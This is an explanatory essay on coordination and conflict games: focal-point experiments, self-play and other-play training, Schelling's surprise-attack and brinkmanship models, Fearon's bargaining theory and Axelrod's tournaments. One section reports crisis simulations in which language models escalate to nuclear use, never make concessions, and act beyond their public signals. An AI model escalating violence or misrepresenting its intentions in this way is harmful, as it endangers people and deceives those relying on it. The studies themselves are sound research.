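| Row defers | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium Row claims and Column defers, and in another Column claims and Row defers. Myerson interprets the first as a society in which Row owns the asset and the second as one in which Column does. In a third equilibrium each claims with probability 0.99, so they fight 98 per cent of the time and both get an average payoff of zero, as if nobody had settled who owned the asset.

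Plato's *Republic* includes a definition of justice as giving each person what is due to him. If everyone believes the asset is due to Row, even a selfish Column will defer, because claiming it would lower Column's payoff from 0 to −1. This also explains how a signature or a handshake can transfer ownership of a house, since it changes what everyone expects and therefore which equilibrium they play. The theory can't show that the result is fair, though, because a rule that gives Row everything is as stable as one that gives Column everything.

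Myerson's example of two islands, one friendly and one aggressive, shows how a leader can help people coordinate. The aggressive island is poor because of its culture, but its people differ from those on the friendly island only in their expectations, so they can escape poverty without acquiring new tastes. To do so, they need someone they all accept as a leader to get their attention and turn their expectations to the better equilibrium. This works only if the leader's plan is an equilibrium. Otherwise, some people will gain by departing from it, however much they respect the leader.

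### What happens when the payoffs differ by ten cents

Economists later repeated Schelling's experiments under controlled conditions. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who simply had to pick an answer with people who had to match a partner. Without the first group, matching answers might only reflect shared tastes. People who were trying to match agreed much more often. When asked for any day of the year, for example, few people in the first group named Christmas Day, but it was a popular choice in the second.

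Their players had no conflict of interest. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) introduced one in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* by making the payoffs slightly unequal. In an unpaid pilot study, they asked people in Chicago to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower, then world-famous, and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. If a pair chose the same building, each would get $100. Ninety per cent of people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them would match 82 per cent of the time. When one player would get an extra dollar for meeting at the Sears Tower and the other an extra dollar for meeting at the AT&T Building, the matching rate fell to 52 per cent, about what coin tosses would achieve.

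In the main experiment, players earned real money and chose between the letters X and Y. X was the more prominent letter. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, using an experimental currency. The table gives the chance that two randomly paired players chose the same letter.

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Crawford and colleagues | van Elten and Penczynski |
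|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% |

Players in the 2008 study did worse than chance when their payoffs differed by only ten cents. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey that Crawford co-wrote, reports that most players in both roles then chose the letter that was better for their partner, so their choices did not match. With larger differences, most chose the letter that was better for themselves. Among the German students, however, a small majority in each role preferred their own higher payoff even when the difference was slight. The main finding of both studies is that focal labels lose most of their effect once the players' interests diverge at all.

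This result limits Schelling's claim but does not overturn it. His own respondents matched only 58 per cent of the time when matching on heads or tails paid one player $3 and the other $2, but a stronger cue could overcome a conflict of interest. In another of his puzzles, a mediator suggested that the loser of $16 take $11 and the finder $5, and each then had to write down a claim. All 15 respondents followed the suggestion, although it favoured the loser.

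### Two explanations

Economists have proposed two main accounts of how people think in these games. In level-k reasoning, a player starts from a guess about what someone would do without thinking strategically. A level-1 player gives the best reply to that behavior, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?" and follows the rule that would be best for the pair if both followed it.

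Either theory can explain why people match when the payoffs are equal. A level-1 player picks X because they expect an unthinking partner to pick it for its prominence. A team reasoner picks X because choosing the prominent letter is a good rule for both players. The theories make different predictions when Row gets ten cents more from Y and Column gets ten cents more from X. Team reasoners should ignore the difference and still choose X. A level-1 player, however, expects the partner to go for the higher payoff, and so chooses the letter the partner prefers. If both players are at level 1, Row chooses X and Column chooses Y, and they fail to match. A level-2 player expects the partner to accept the lower payoff, and so chooses the letter that pays themselves more. Two level-2 players therefore also fail to match. Players match only if one of them has thought one step further than the other.

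van Elten and Penczynski had students explain their reasoning to a team-mate. Each student wrote a suggested choice with reasons, both then made a final decision, and the computer used one of the two decisions at random, which gave the students an incentive to be persuasive. One of them wrote that for four cents a person could afford to give in, added that the other side would be thinking the same, and therefore recommended taking the letter that paid their own side more. This is level-2 reasoning. Research assistants classified the messages. When the payoffs were equal, 48 of the 56 messages with some strategic reasoning started from the prominence of X. When they differed slightly, only 9 of 92 did, and 70 assumed that an unthinking player would go for the higher payoff.

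People seem to use both methods. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found support mainly for team reasoning in one laboratory and for level-k reasoning in the other. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) found that people are more likely to reason as a team when the outcome that is best for the pair also has more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

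### Machines trained with copies of themselves

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, practising against or alongside copies of themselves. This works well in chess but can go wrong in games of coordination. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues gave a simple example in a paper on "other-play". Two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

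A program that trains with its own copy will settle on one of the nine better levers as a convention, and the two copies will always earn 1. Which lever it settles on is an accident of training, so a second program, trained separately in the same way, will probably settle on another. Pairs trained separately like this match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

Other-play fixes this by making such conventions useless during training too. It randomly relabels the game for one of the partners, using only relabellings that leave the payoffs unchanged. Any of the nine better levers may then appear to the partner as any other of the nine, so a program that favours one of them earns only 0.11 on average, even in training. The 0.9 lever is never relabelled, because no other lever has the same payoff, so programs trained this way all learn to choose it. In the card game Hanabi, where players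 give one another hints about hidden cards, Hu's team shuffled the colours. Their programs then played better with separately trained programs and with people.

Other-play prevents programs from using labels, which Schelling's respondents relied on. They can still use uniqueness, much as people went to the only house on the map. But the programmer has to know which labels are interchangeable. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that several incompatible strategies can be equally good under other-play, so separately trained programs may still choose different ones unless they share a way of breaking ties. In the same year, Hu and colleagues proposed "off-belief learning", in which a program interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them by a simple fixed rule, such as at random. This prevents the two from developing a private code. Repeating the procedure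 produces a hierarchy of strategies much like level-k reasoning.

Programs that have to work with people can also train with more varied partners. DJ Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a group of programs separately on a cooperative cooking game, saved unskilled early versions as well as finished ones, and then trained a new program to work with all of them.

### Do language models find the same things obvious?

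Language models learn from human writing, so they might share people's focal points without any special training. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on the 28 questions that Bardsley's team had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the models to pick any answer, to guess what another person had picked, or to coordinate with a partner. The main comparison used seven openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, each of which answered every question 90 times, with the options in varying order.

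The models agreed with one another more than people did when both were told only to pick an option. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people who are only picking have no reason to agree, and models whose answers vary little will match even without coordinating. People caught up when told to coordinate. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones, where the models tended to choose options central in some way and people drew on a wider range of cues. Models from the same family matched one another more often than models from different families, which is a mild version of the problem with self-play.

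More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. When Aharon and colleagues turned up the reasoning setting of GPT-oss-120B, it often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option on the list. The order was random, so a partner could easily have seen a different option first. Asking the models to choose what people would find most salient also had little effect. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to people raised the models' agreement to the human level or above. But two models can agree on an answer that few people would give, so agreement among models alone does not show that they would coordinate well with a person.

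The researchers also had models predict where searchers had found 65 missing hikers. Prompts about how lost people behave improved the best average prediction by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where another model classified the hiker as having ended up near a salient feature, such as a stream crossing, the improvement was 170 metres, on an average error of 2,580 metres. But that model was given the location where each hiker was found, so a search team could not identify these cases in advance.

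A bargaining game came closer to Schelling's mixed-motive puzzles. Two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. One natural solution is to give each disk to the nearest player. Two GPT-oss models played against the recorded choices of many students from an earlier study. The smaller model averaged 28.5 points and the students averaged 18.8. The larger model also averaged 28.5, but the students averaged 32.0 because it contested fewer disks.

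## Why do conflicts start that neither side wants?

Players who agree about which outcome is best can still end up with a worse one. Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder suspects him of being about to shoot, and either suspicion is a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He was thinking of two nuclear powers, each of which would do better in a war by starting it.

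The stag hunt has the same structure if "friendly" means holding fire and "aggressive" means attacking. With Myerson's payoffs, holding fire is the better choice only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the chance is 60 per cent, holding fire earns 30 on average and attacking earns 32. A side that prefers peace to any other outcome therefore attacks anyway, and to an outsider this would look like greed.

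### When fear feeds on itself

Fear of attack seems to grow naturally by itself. They think we may attack, so they may attack, so we had better attack. Schelling asked whether rational players would reason their way into a war like this. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks by surprise gets h, its victim loses h, and if both attack at once each gets 0. Each side also has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or by mistake.

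If P is the other side's chance of such an attack, holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so holding back is better as long as P is less than 1 − h. With h = 0.5, a 20 per cent chance on each side gives neither a reason to attack. Each can see that the other has no reason to attack either, so the chance stays at 20 per cent. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, the first side foresees this, and war is certain. Fear either leaves the chance of attack unchanged or makes war certain, and never raises the chance from 20 per cent to 30 or 40.

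Schelling got the gradual build-up he was looking for only when he changed how the players respond to danger. If the householder's trigger finger gets less steady as his fear grows, the burglar sees this and gets more frightened too. Calm governments can behave in the same way if they depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew that must tell bombers from seagulls can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of attack will tell its crew to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, which makes the government more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

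How far the chances of attack rise depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that each side's chance of attacking is 2 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 per cent, and if each adds all of it, they keep climbing.

In this situation a government can make itself safer by making its enemy feel safer. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. He also praised the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, which would have let each side see that the other was not preparing to attack. In one version of his model, two equally trustworthy sides that must have identical warning systems do best with none. But they could hardly enforce a deal that only made their systems less sensitive, because neither can inspect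 how the other's officers will treat doubtful evidence.

### Arms races between peaceful governments

Schelling's rational players know each other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, dropped this assumption and found that fear can then spread step by step among rational players. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's. This cost may be political or moral as well as financial.

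| A government's payoff | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −c | µ − c |
| It does not build | −d | 0 |

Here d is the harm from being the only one without the weapon, and µ is the benefit from being the only one with it. Since d is larger than any possible cost of building, every government would build if it were sure the other would. A government whose cost is below µ builds regardless of what it expects the other to do.

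Suppose that d is 10, µ is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Five per cent of governments have costs below 0.4 and always build. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance of facing one of them should build if its own cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, which is true of 11 per cent. But if 11 per cent build, the cost below which a government should build rises to about 1.46, and 18 per cent have costs below that. Repeating the calculation gives 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and then 100 per cent. Every government builds, although 95 per cent of them would most like nobody to build.

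The process can also stop early. If the other 95 per cent all had costs between 6 and 8, the limit of 0.88 would bring in nobody new. The outcome therefore depends on how many governments are aggressive and how many are nearly so. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that arms races spiral partly because leaders do not understand the spiral, but in this model leaders build arms because they understand it completely.

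Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talking first makes an arms race less likely, even though every government wants the other to stay unarmed and would say whatever achieves that. Each government announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove". The most aggressive and the most peaceful governments say "dove", and those in between say "hawk". After two hawkish messages neither builds, after one of each both build, and after two dovish messages only the aggressive governments build. Governments in the middle are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other's choice, and after saying "hawk" they always know what that choice will be. Since the middle group doesn't say "dove", there is a gap in costs between the aggressive and peaceful governments that do, and this gap stops fear from spreading. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms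 race falls almost to zero.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of these tactics. In 1912 Britain sincerely tried to talk Germany out of a race to build battleships, and Germany took a hawkish line. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of the British one, but he did not intend to keep it. Such cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because historians judge who was sincere after seeing what each side did. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that talk would not help where striking first brings a large advantage or where the danger comes from false alarms.

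### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling saw that a danger neither side fully controls can also be a bargaining tool. Suppose a man in a rowing boat tells his companion to row or he will drown them both. She won't believe him, but if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, she may start rowing. Nuclear powers have the same difficulty threatening all-out war over a small dispute, and Schelling thought they could solve it the same way, by threatening a risk of disaster.

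A threatened side that would lose 10 by yielding and 100 in a disaster should yield once standing firm carries more than a 10 per cent risk of disaster, because its expected loss then exceeds 10. The side making the threat runs the same risk. If it would lose 20 by dropping its demand and 100 in a disaster, it can accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. Any risk between 10 and 20 per cent is then tolerable for the side making the threat and too high for its target. If the target would lose 30 by yielding, any risk high enough to make it yield would be too high for the side making the threat, so the threat should fail.

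Risk also builds up. At 2 per cent a week, the chance of disaster is 9.6 per cent over five weeks and 11.4 per cent over six. The target should hold out if it expects its opponent to give up within five weeks, and yield at once if it expects the crisis to last longer. Getting through the first week safely is no evidence that the risk was small, and Schelling compared it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

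A government's threat that it might attack works only if the outcome is partly outside its control. If the government can decide later, the opponent can guess that it will decide against disaster. Schelling thought that crises create this loss of control by themselves, because officers misread signals and a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. Governments seldom admit to such failings, but their opponents can take them into account.

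Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, rather than the cliff edge people often imagine, where a leader can stand and decide whether to jump. A climber who steps onto the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the person roped to him. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of this kind.

Limited war can serve the same purpose because, besides inflicting losses, it raises the chance of a much larger war. A Western force too weak to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe might therefore still deter one. Introducing a new weapon or widening the area of fighting puts more pressure on the enemy even if it brings no military advantage, so a losing side may want to keep a moderate risk of all-out war rather than eliminate it.

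A small risk of disaster is especially useful for making an opponent stop something he is already doing. A threat meant to make him stop often works only if the punishment begins before he complies. A government can't sensibly start a disaster that is certain, but it can start running a 1 per cent risk of one each week and offer to end the risk when its demands are met.

Brinkmanship can also make a rival fear a surprise attack. Putting forces on alert adds pressure by raising the risk of war, but it looks much like preparing to strike. A government that tries to win a concession by raising that risk from 5 to 12 per cent may convince its rival that attacking first is safer than waiting. The tactic is least dangerous when neither side would gain much from surprise. Past cases also make it hard to judge how well the tactic works. Schelling believed that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958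 succeeded precisely because it was risky, but nobody can observe how large the risk was.

### Why bargainers miss a deal

These arguments explain how a crisis can get out of control, but not why the parties failed to settle beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon took up this question in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) and showed that, under very broad conditions, rational states can find a settlement that both prefer to a costly and risky war.

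Suppose that states A and B both claim territory worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would be better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. The range of acceptable deals is 20 wide, equal to their combined losses from fighting. More destructive weapons widen the range, which makes war harder to explain.

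Fearon found essentially two ways rational states could still end up fighting. The first is that states have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misstate it. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9, war is worth 80 to A. B still believes the chance is 0.6 and will not concede more than 70, so they fight. A could announce that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak A would make the same announcement. Running a real risk is more convincing because a bluffer would be less willing to do it, which gives governments another reason for brinkmanship.

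The second is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A can promise to leave B with 40, but next year war will be worth nothing to B, so A will be able to demand nearly everything. B may prefer to fight now for an expected 30. In the experiment on preventive wars described earlier, subjects fought less when the rising side could commit to a deal.

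Surprise attack raises a similar difficulty. If the side that strikes first wins with probability 0.8, a first strike is worth 70 to either side. No division of 100 gives both sides 70, so any agreement gives at least one of them a reason to break it.

Slantchev adds that peace may cost too much. Military threats work well in his models, but they are expensive, and a government that would have to keep paying for them may choose to fight instead.

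Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rival states nearly always have secrets and can seldom bind themselves to agreements, yet they are usually at peace. Gartzke concluded that whether a particular war breaks out depends partly on chance, and compared explaining it to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

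Other critics doubt that leaders calculate this way. Jervis argued that leaders' biases distort how they read an enemy's intentions and can turn modest fears into hostility. Schelling, too, acknowledged that a government is a group of people who want different things and judge the enemy differently, so its decision in a crisis may be unpredictable.

The historical evidence does not settle the dispute. Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable, which resembles Fearon's commitment problem. Jervis thought that war came in 1914 because each continental power believed that striking first would give it a major advantage. The arithmetic of surprise attack explains why they acted on that belief, but if the generals were wrong about the advantage, it does not explain why they believed in it. Fearon found historical examples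 that made both of his mechanisms plausible. It is hard to show more than plausibility because leaders had reason to hide the beliefs that matter most.

### Language models in simulated crises

In a simulation, researchers can record what each side says privately and rerun the same crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, each run by a copy of the same language model. Over 14 turns, the models chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Each of five models played each of three scenarios ten times. The table gives violent actions as a percentage of all actions in the scenario that began without a crisis.

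| Model | Violent but not nuclear | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65 | 7.08 |

GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models built up their armed forces in every scenario, although they could have disarmed. In one game, GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack on a neighbour as necessary to neutralise the neighbour's new nuclear weapons, much as the householder might justify shooting the burglar. However, the nations in the peaceful scenario already had conflicting goals, and these models are now several generations old.

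Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move, sent a public signal, and then chose an action that could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

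Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited use, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. The next table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached the highest levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

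Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme move. Schelling used the image of a slope to describe this kind of slip.

The threats mostly failed, as the other side de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

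At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adapt. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool, like Schelling's man with the bloodshot eyes, but it won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. GPT-5.2 was restrained when there was no deadline, and its rivals learned that they could safely exploit this. It lost all four games without a deadline against other models.

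GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games that had a deadline. In one of the eight, it held back for 18 turns and launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn. This fits the arithmetic of risk, since a side that is about to lose everything by holding back should accept a much larger chance of disaster than a side that would lose only 10. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

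Payne also concludes that believable threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, and the difference may come from the models' tendencies more than from credibility.

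The rules may account for much of the aggression. A side gained territory by taking a more extreme action than its opponent, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. According to Payne's detailed description, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, too late for a threat to prevent the move it was meant to deter. Payne takes the frequent use of nuclear weapons as a sign that the models lack the human taboo against it, but no people played the game for comparison. He cites a study that did include people, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China and found earlier language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

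## What did Axelrod's tournaments find, and do they hold up?

A government that cheats or backs down in one crisis will usually face the same rival in the next. Axelrod's tournaments isolated this kind of repeated interaction by having computer programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another many times. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won both tournaments. Many readers concluded that it was the best way to play. Researchers have since reexamined the original scores and code to find out how much the result depended on the rules, the other entrants and luck.

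### The first tournament

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a contest between 14 programs, most of them written by people who had published on game theory. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a fifteenth program, Random, which cooperated half the time. The payoffs for each move were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average points per match, regardless of who scored more in any particular match.

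The psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat, the shortest program in the tournament, and it won with an average of 504 points. Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi's program came second with 500. The Random program came last with 276, just behind the longest program, which had 77 lines and scored 282. Many entrants knew that tit for tat had done well in a trial run and had tried to improve on it.

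Eight programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, except possibly in the last couple of moves. They took the top eight places with scores of 472 to 504, while the best of the others scored 401. Nice programs got about 600 points per match against each other, and tit for tat earned almost two-thirds of its total in these matches.

The order of the nice programs therefore depended on how they did against the other programs. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) called two of the lower-ranked programs, one by James Graaskamp and one by Leslie Downing, "kingmakers" because they largely determined which nice program won.

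| Nice program | Average score | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504 | 597 | 597 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 |
| Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 |
| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 |

Downing's program estimated the chance that its opponent would cooperate after the program cooperated, and the chance after it defected, and then chose whatever would score best in the long run. Before it had any evidence, it set both chances at one-half. Those estimates describe an opponent that doesn't react to the program's moves, against which defecting scores best, so the program defected on its first two moves. Most of the nice programs then traded defections with it for a long time. Only tit for tat and the program by Tideman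 and Chieruzzi responded in a way that led it to calculate that cooperating would score better.

Tit for tat needed both kingmakers, the Graaskamp and Downing entries, to win. By the published scores, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have beaten it by 514 to 498 without Graaskamp, and Rudy Nydegger's would have beaten it by 509 to 498 without Downing.

Tit for tat won the tournament without outscoring any opponent in a match. A player outscores its opponent only by defecting more often, and tit for tat never does, because each of its defections follows one by its opponent, so it can at best draw. It won because its draws were usually worth nearly 600 points, while more aggressive programs often won matches in which both sides scored under 300.

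Johann Joss's program, for example, played tit for tat but defected after one in ten of its opponent's cooperative moves. In one match against tit for tat, both cooperated until Joss defected on the sixth move. Tit for tat defected in reply on the seventh, just as Joss went back to cooperating. Joss defected in reply on the eighth, and the two kept alternating defections. On move 25 Joss made another unprovoked defection, after which both defected for the rest of the match. Joss won by 241 to 236, and each scored less than half of the 600 points available.

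Axelrod thought the experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. James Friedman's program, which never cooperated again after a single defection, came seventh of the eight nice programs. Three programs that nobody entered would have beaten tit for tat against the same entries. A version of Downing's program that began by assuming that opponents respond to its moves would have averaged 542. Look Ahead, which was based on methods from computer chess, would have averaged 520. "Tit for two tats", which defects only after two defections in a row, would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to everyone he invited as a sample entry, and anyone who submitted it would have won.

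### The second tournament

Axelrod sent his analysis to the original entrants and advertised for new ones in computer hobbyist magazines for a second tournament. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that it drew 62 entries, plus Random. The entrants came from six countries and ranged from professors to a ten-year-old. Any of them could have entered tit for tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again.

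In the first tournament, players knew that a match would last 200 moves and could safely defect at the end. In the second, they knew only that each move had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last. Axelrod drew five match lengths beforehand, from 63 to 308 moves, and used the same five for every pair. They averaged 151 moves, so two players who always cooperated would average 453 points each. Tit for tat scored 434.73 and the runner-up, by Danny Champion, scored 433.88.

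Nice programs did well again, taking fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen. But being very forgiving had become a mistake. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, and it came only 24th.

One reason was a program called Tester, which defected on the first move to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, Tester cooperated once and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting on every second move. Tit for two tats never punished this, because Tester never defected twice in a row. Once this pattern began, Tester averaged 4 points a move and tit for two tats averaged 1.5. A subtler program, Tranquilizer, cooperated for a dozen moves or more before it began mixing in defections.

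After reading the report on the first tournament, some entrants concluded that they should be forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving programs. The exploiters lowered the first group's scores but did badly themselves, because too many opponents retaliated. Tester, for example, came 46th and Tranquilizer 27th. Entrants as a whole had still learned something, as the average score rose from 2.10 points a move in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second.

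Axelrod also asked whether tit for tat would have won against a different mix of opponents. He found that he could predict a program's overall score quite accurately from its results against five of the others. He then recalculated the standings six times. In five of these recalculations, he treated the kind of opponent that one of the five programs represented as if it had been five times as common. In the sixth, he gave five times as much weight to the part of the scores that the five programs didn't explain. Tit for tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other. The mixes were very different from the original, but every opponent still came from the same 63 programs.

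### Letting the successful multiply

Axelrod simulated a long series of future tournaments in which successful programs became more common, because people would probably not re-enter a program that had finished near the bottom. He treated the 63 programs as species that began in equal numbers. In each generation, a program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its average score against the current population.

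A small example shows why this differs from repeating the tournament. Suppose that a third of the players always cooperate, a third always defect and a third play tit for tat, in matches of 200 moves. Defectors do best in the first generation, with 2.34 points a move to tit for tat's 2.33 and the cooperators' 2.00. But the cooperators are the only players they can exploit for long, so the defectors' scores fall as cooperators become rarer. The defectors' share of the population peaks at about 36 per cent in the third generation and then falls towards zero, while tit for tat takes over most of the population.

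Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, also died out. It generally played tit for tat, but from move 37 onwards it defected at random more and more often unless the opponent retaliated at once. It came eighth in the tournament and did well for about 200 generations of the simulation. By then the programs it exploited were disappearing, and by the thousandth generation it was gone. Tit for tat led from the start, and after a thousand generations it was the most common program and the fastest-growing.

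Axelrod called this an ecological analysis rather than an evolutionary one, because no new strategies could appear. Tit for tat did well in the simulation against the other successful entries, but it wasn't tested against strategies that nobody had thought of entering.

### Would other rules have produced another winner?

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argued in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit for tat's victory depended on choices that Axelrod never justified. This Rapoport is Amnon, who co-wrote the program that came sixth in the first tournament.

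They first changed the format to a preliminary stage and a final, as in many sports tournaments. They split the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final of three. They did this for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, using Axelrod's published scores.

| Program | Reached the final (%) | Won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4 | 30.0 |
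| Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 39.9 | 24.8 |
| Tit for tat | 42.1 | 11.0 |
| Nydegger | 41.5 | 10.2 |
| Grofman | 31.0 | 10.0 |
| Shubik | 24.4 | 6.7 |
| Friedman | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| Davis | 13.8 | 2.1 |

Tit for tat reached more finals than any other program but won only about a quarter of them. The other seven programs, including Random, together won 0.3 per cent of the tournaments.

The scores suggest a rather narrow reason for what looks like a heavy defeat for tit for tat. When Tideman and Chieruzzi's program met tit for tat, it scored 600 and tit for tat scored 595. They would get these scores if both cooperated for 198 moves (594 points each), Tideman and Chieruzzi's program defected on the last two, and tit for tat retaliated on the last. Stein and Rapoport's program got the same scores against tit for tat. None of the other six nice programs gained anything in this way.

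Those few points hardly matter in an ordinary round robin, but they can decide a final between three nice programs, which otherwise tie. Rapoport and colleagues give an example in which Stein and Rapoport's program met tit for tat and Nydegger's program in the final. Based on the published scores, Stein and Rapoport's program won with 1,796 points to 1,795 for each of the others. The two programs that did best in the regrouped tournaments were thus the two that defected at the very end, which they could do only because they knew when the game would end. Axelrod removed that possibility in his second tournament.

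Rapoport and colleagues also rescored the first tournament by matches won. Tit for tat won no matches, so it drops to last place, while Scott Feld's program rises from eleventh on points to first. They point out that most sports rank competitors by wins, rather than by goals scored in football or pieces captured in chess. They add that many entries seem to have been designed to beat their opponents.

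Wins are a poor measure of success in this game. A program that always defects can never lose a match, because it gets at least as much as its opponent on every move. If only wins counted, everyone should always defect, and there would be no dilemma. Axelrod made a similar point about a 1981 article in which Roy Behr rescored the tournament by the difference between the players' points. This makes the game zero-sum, so players gain nothing by cooperating. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter called victories over individual opponents "totally irrelevant" because a player's total score is what matters.

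The sporting comparison fails for the same reason. A payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma already stands for everything the player wants, whereas capturing a bishop in chess is only a means of winning. A shop that makes a good living doesn't fail because its supplier makes a slightly better one. Some rivals do care mainly about staying ahead of each other, as two states preparing for war might, but they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The entrants had also been told to maximise points, so it is hardly fair to judge them by wins.

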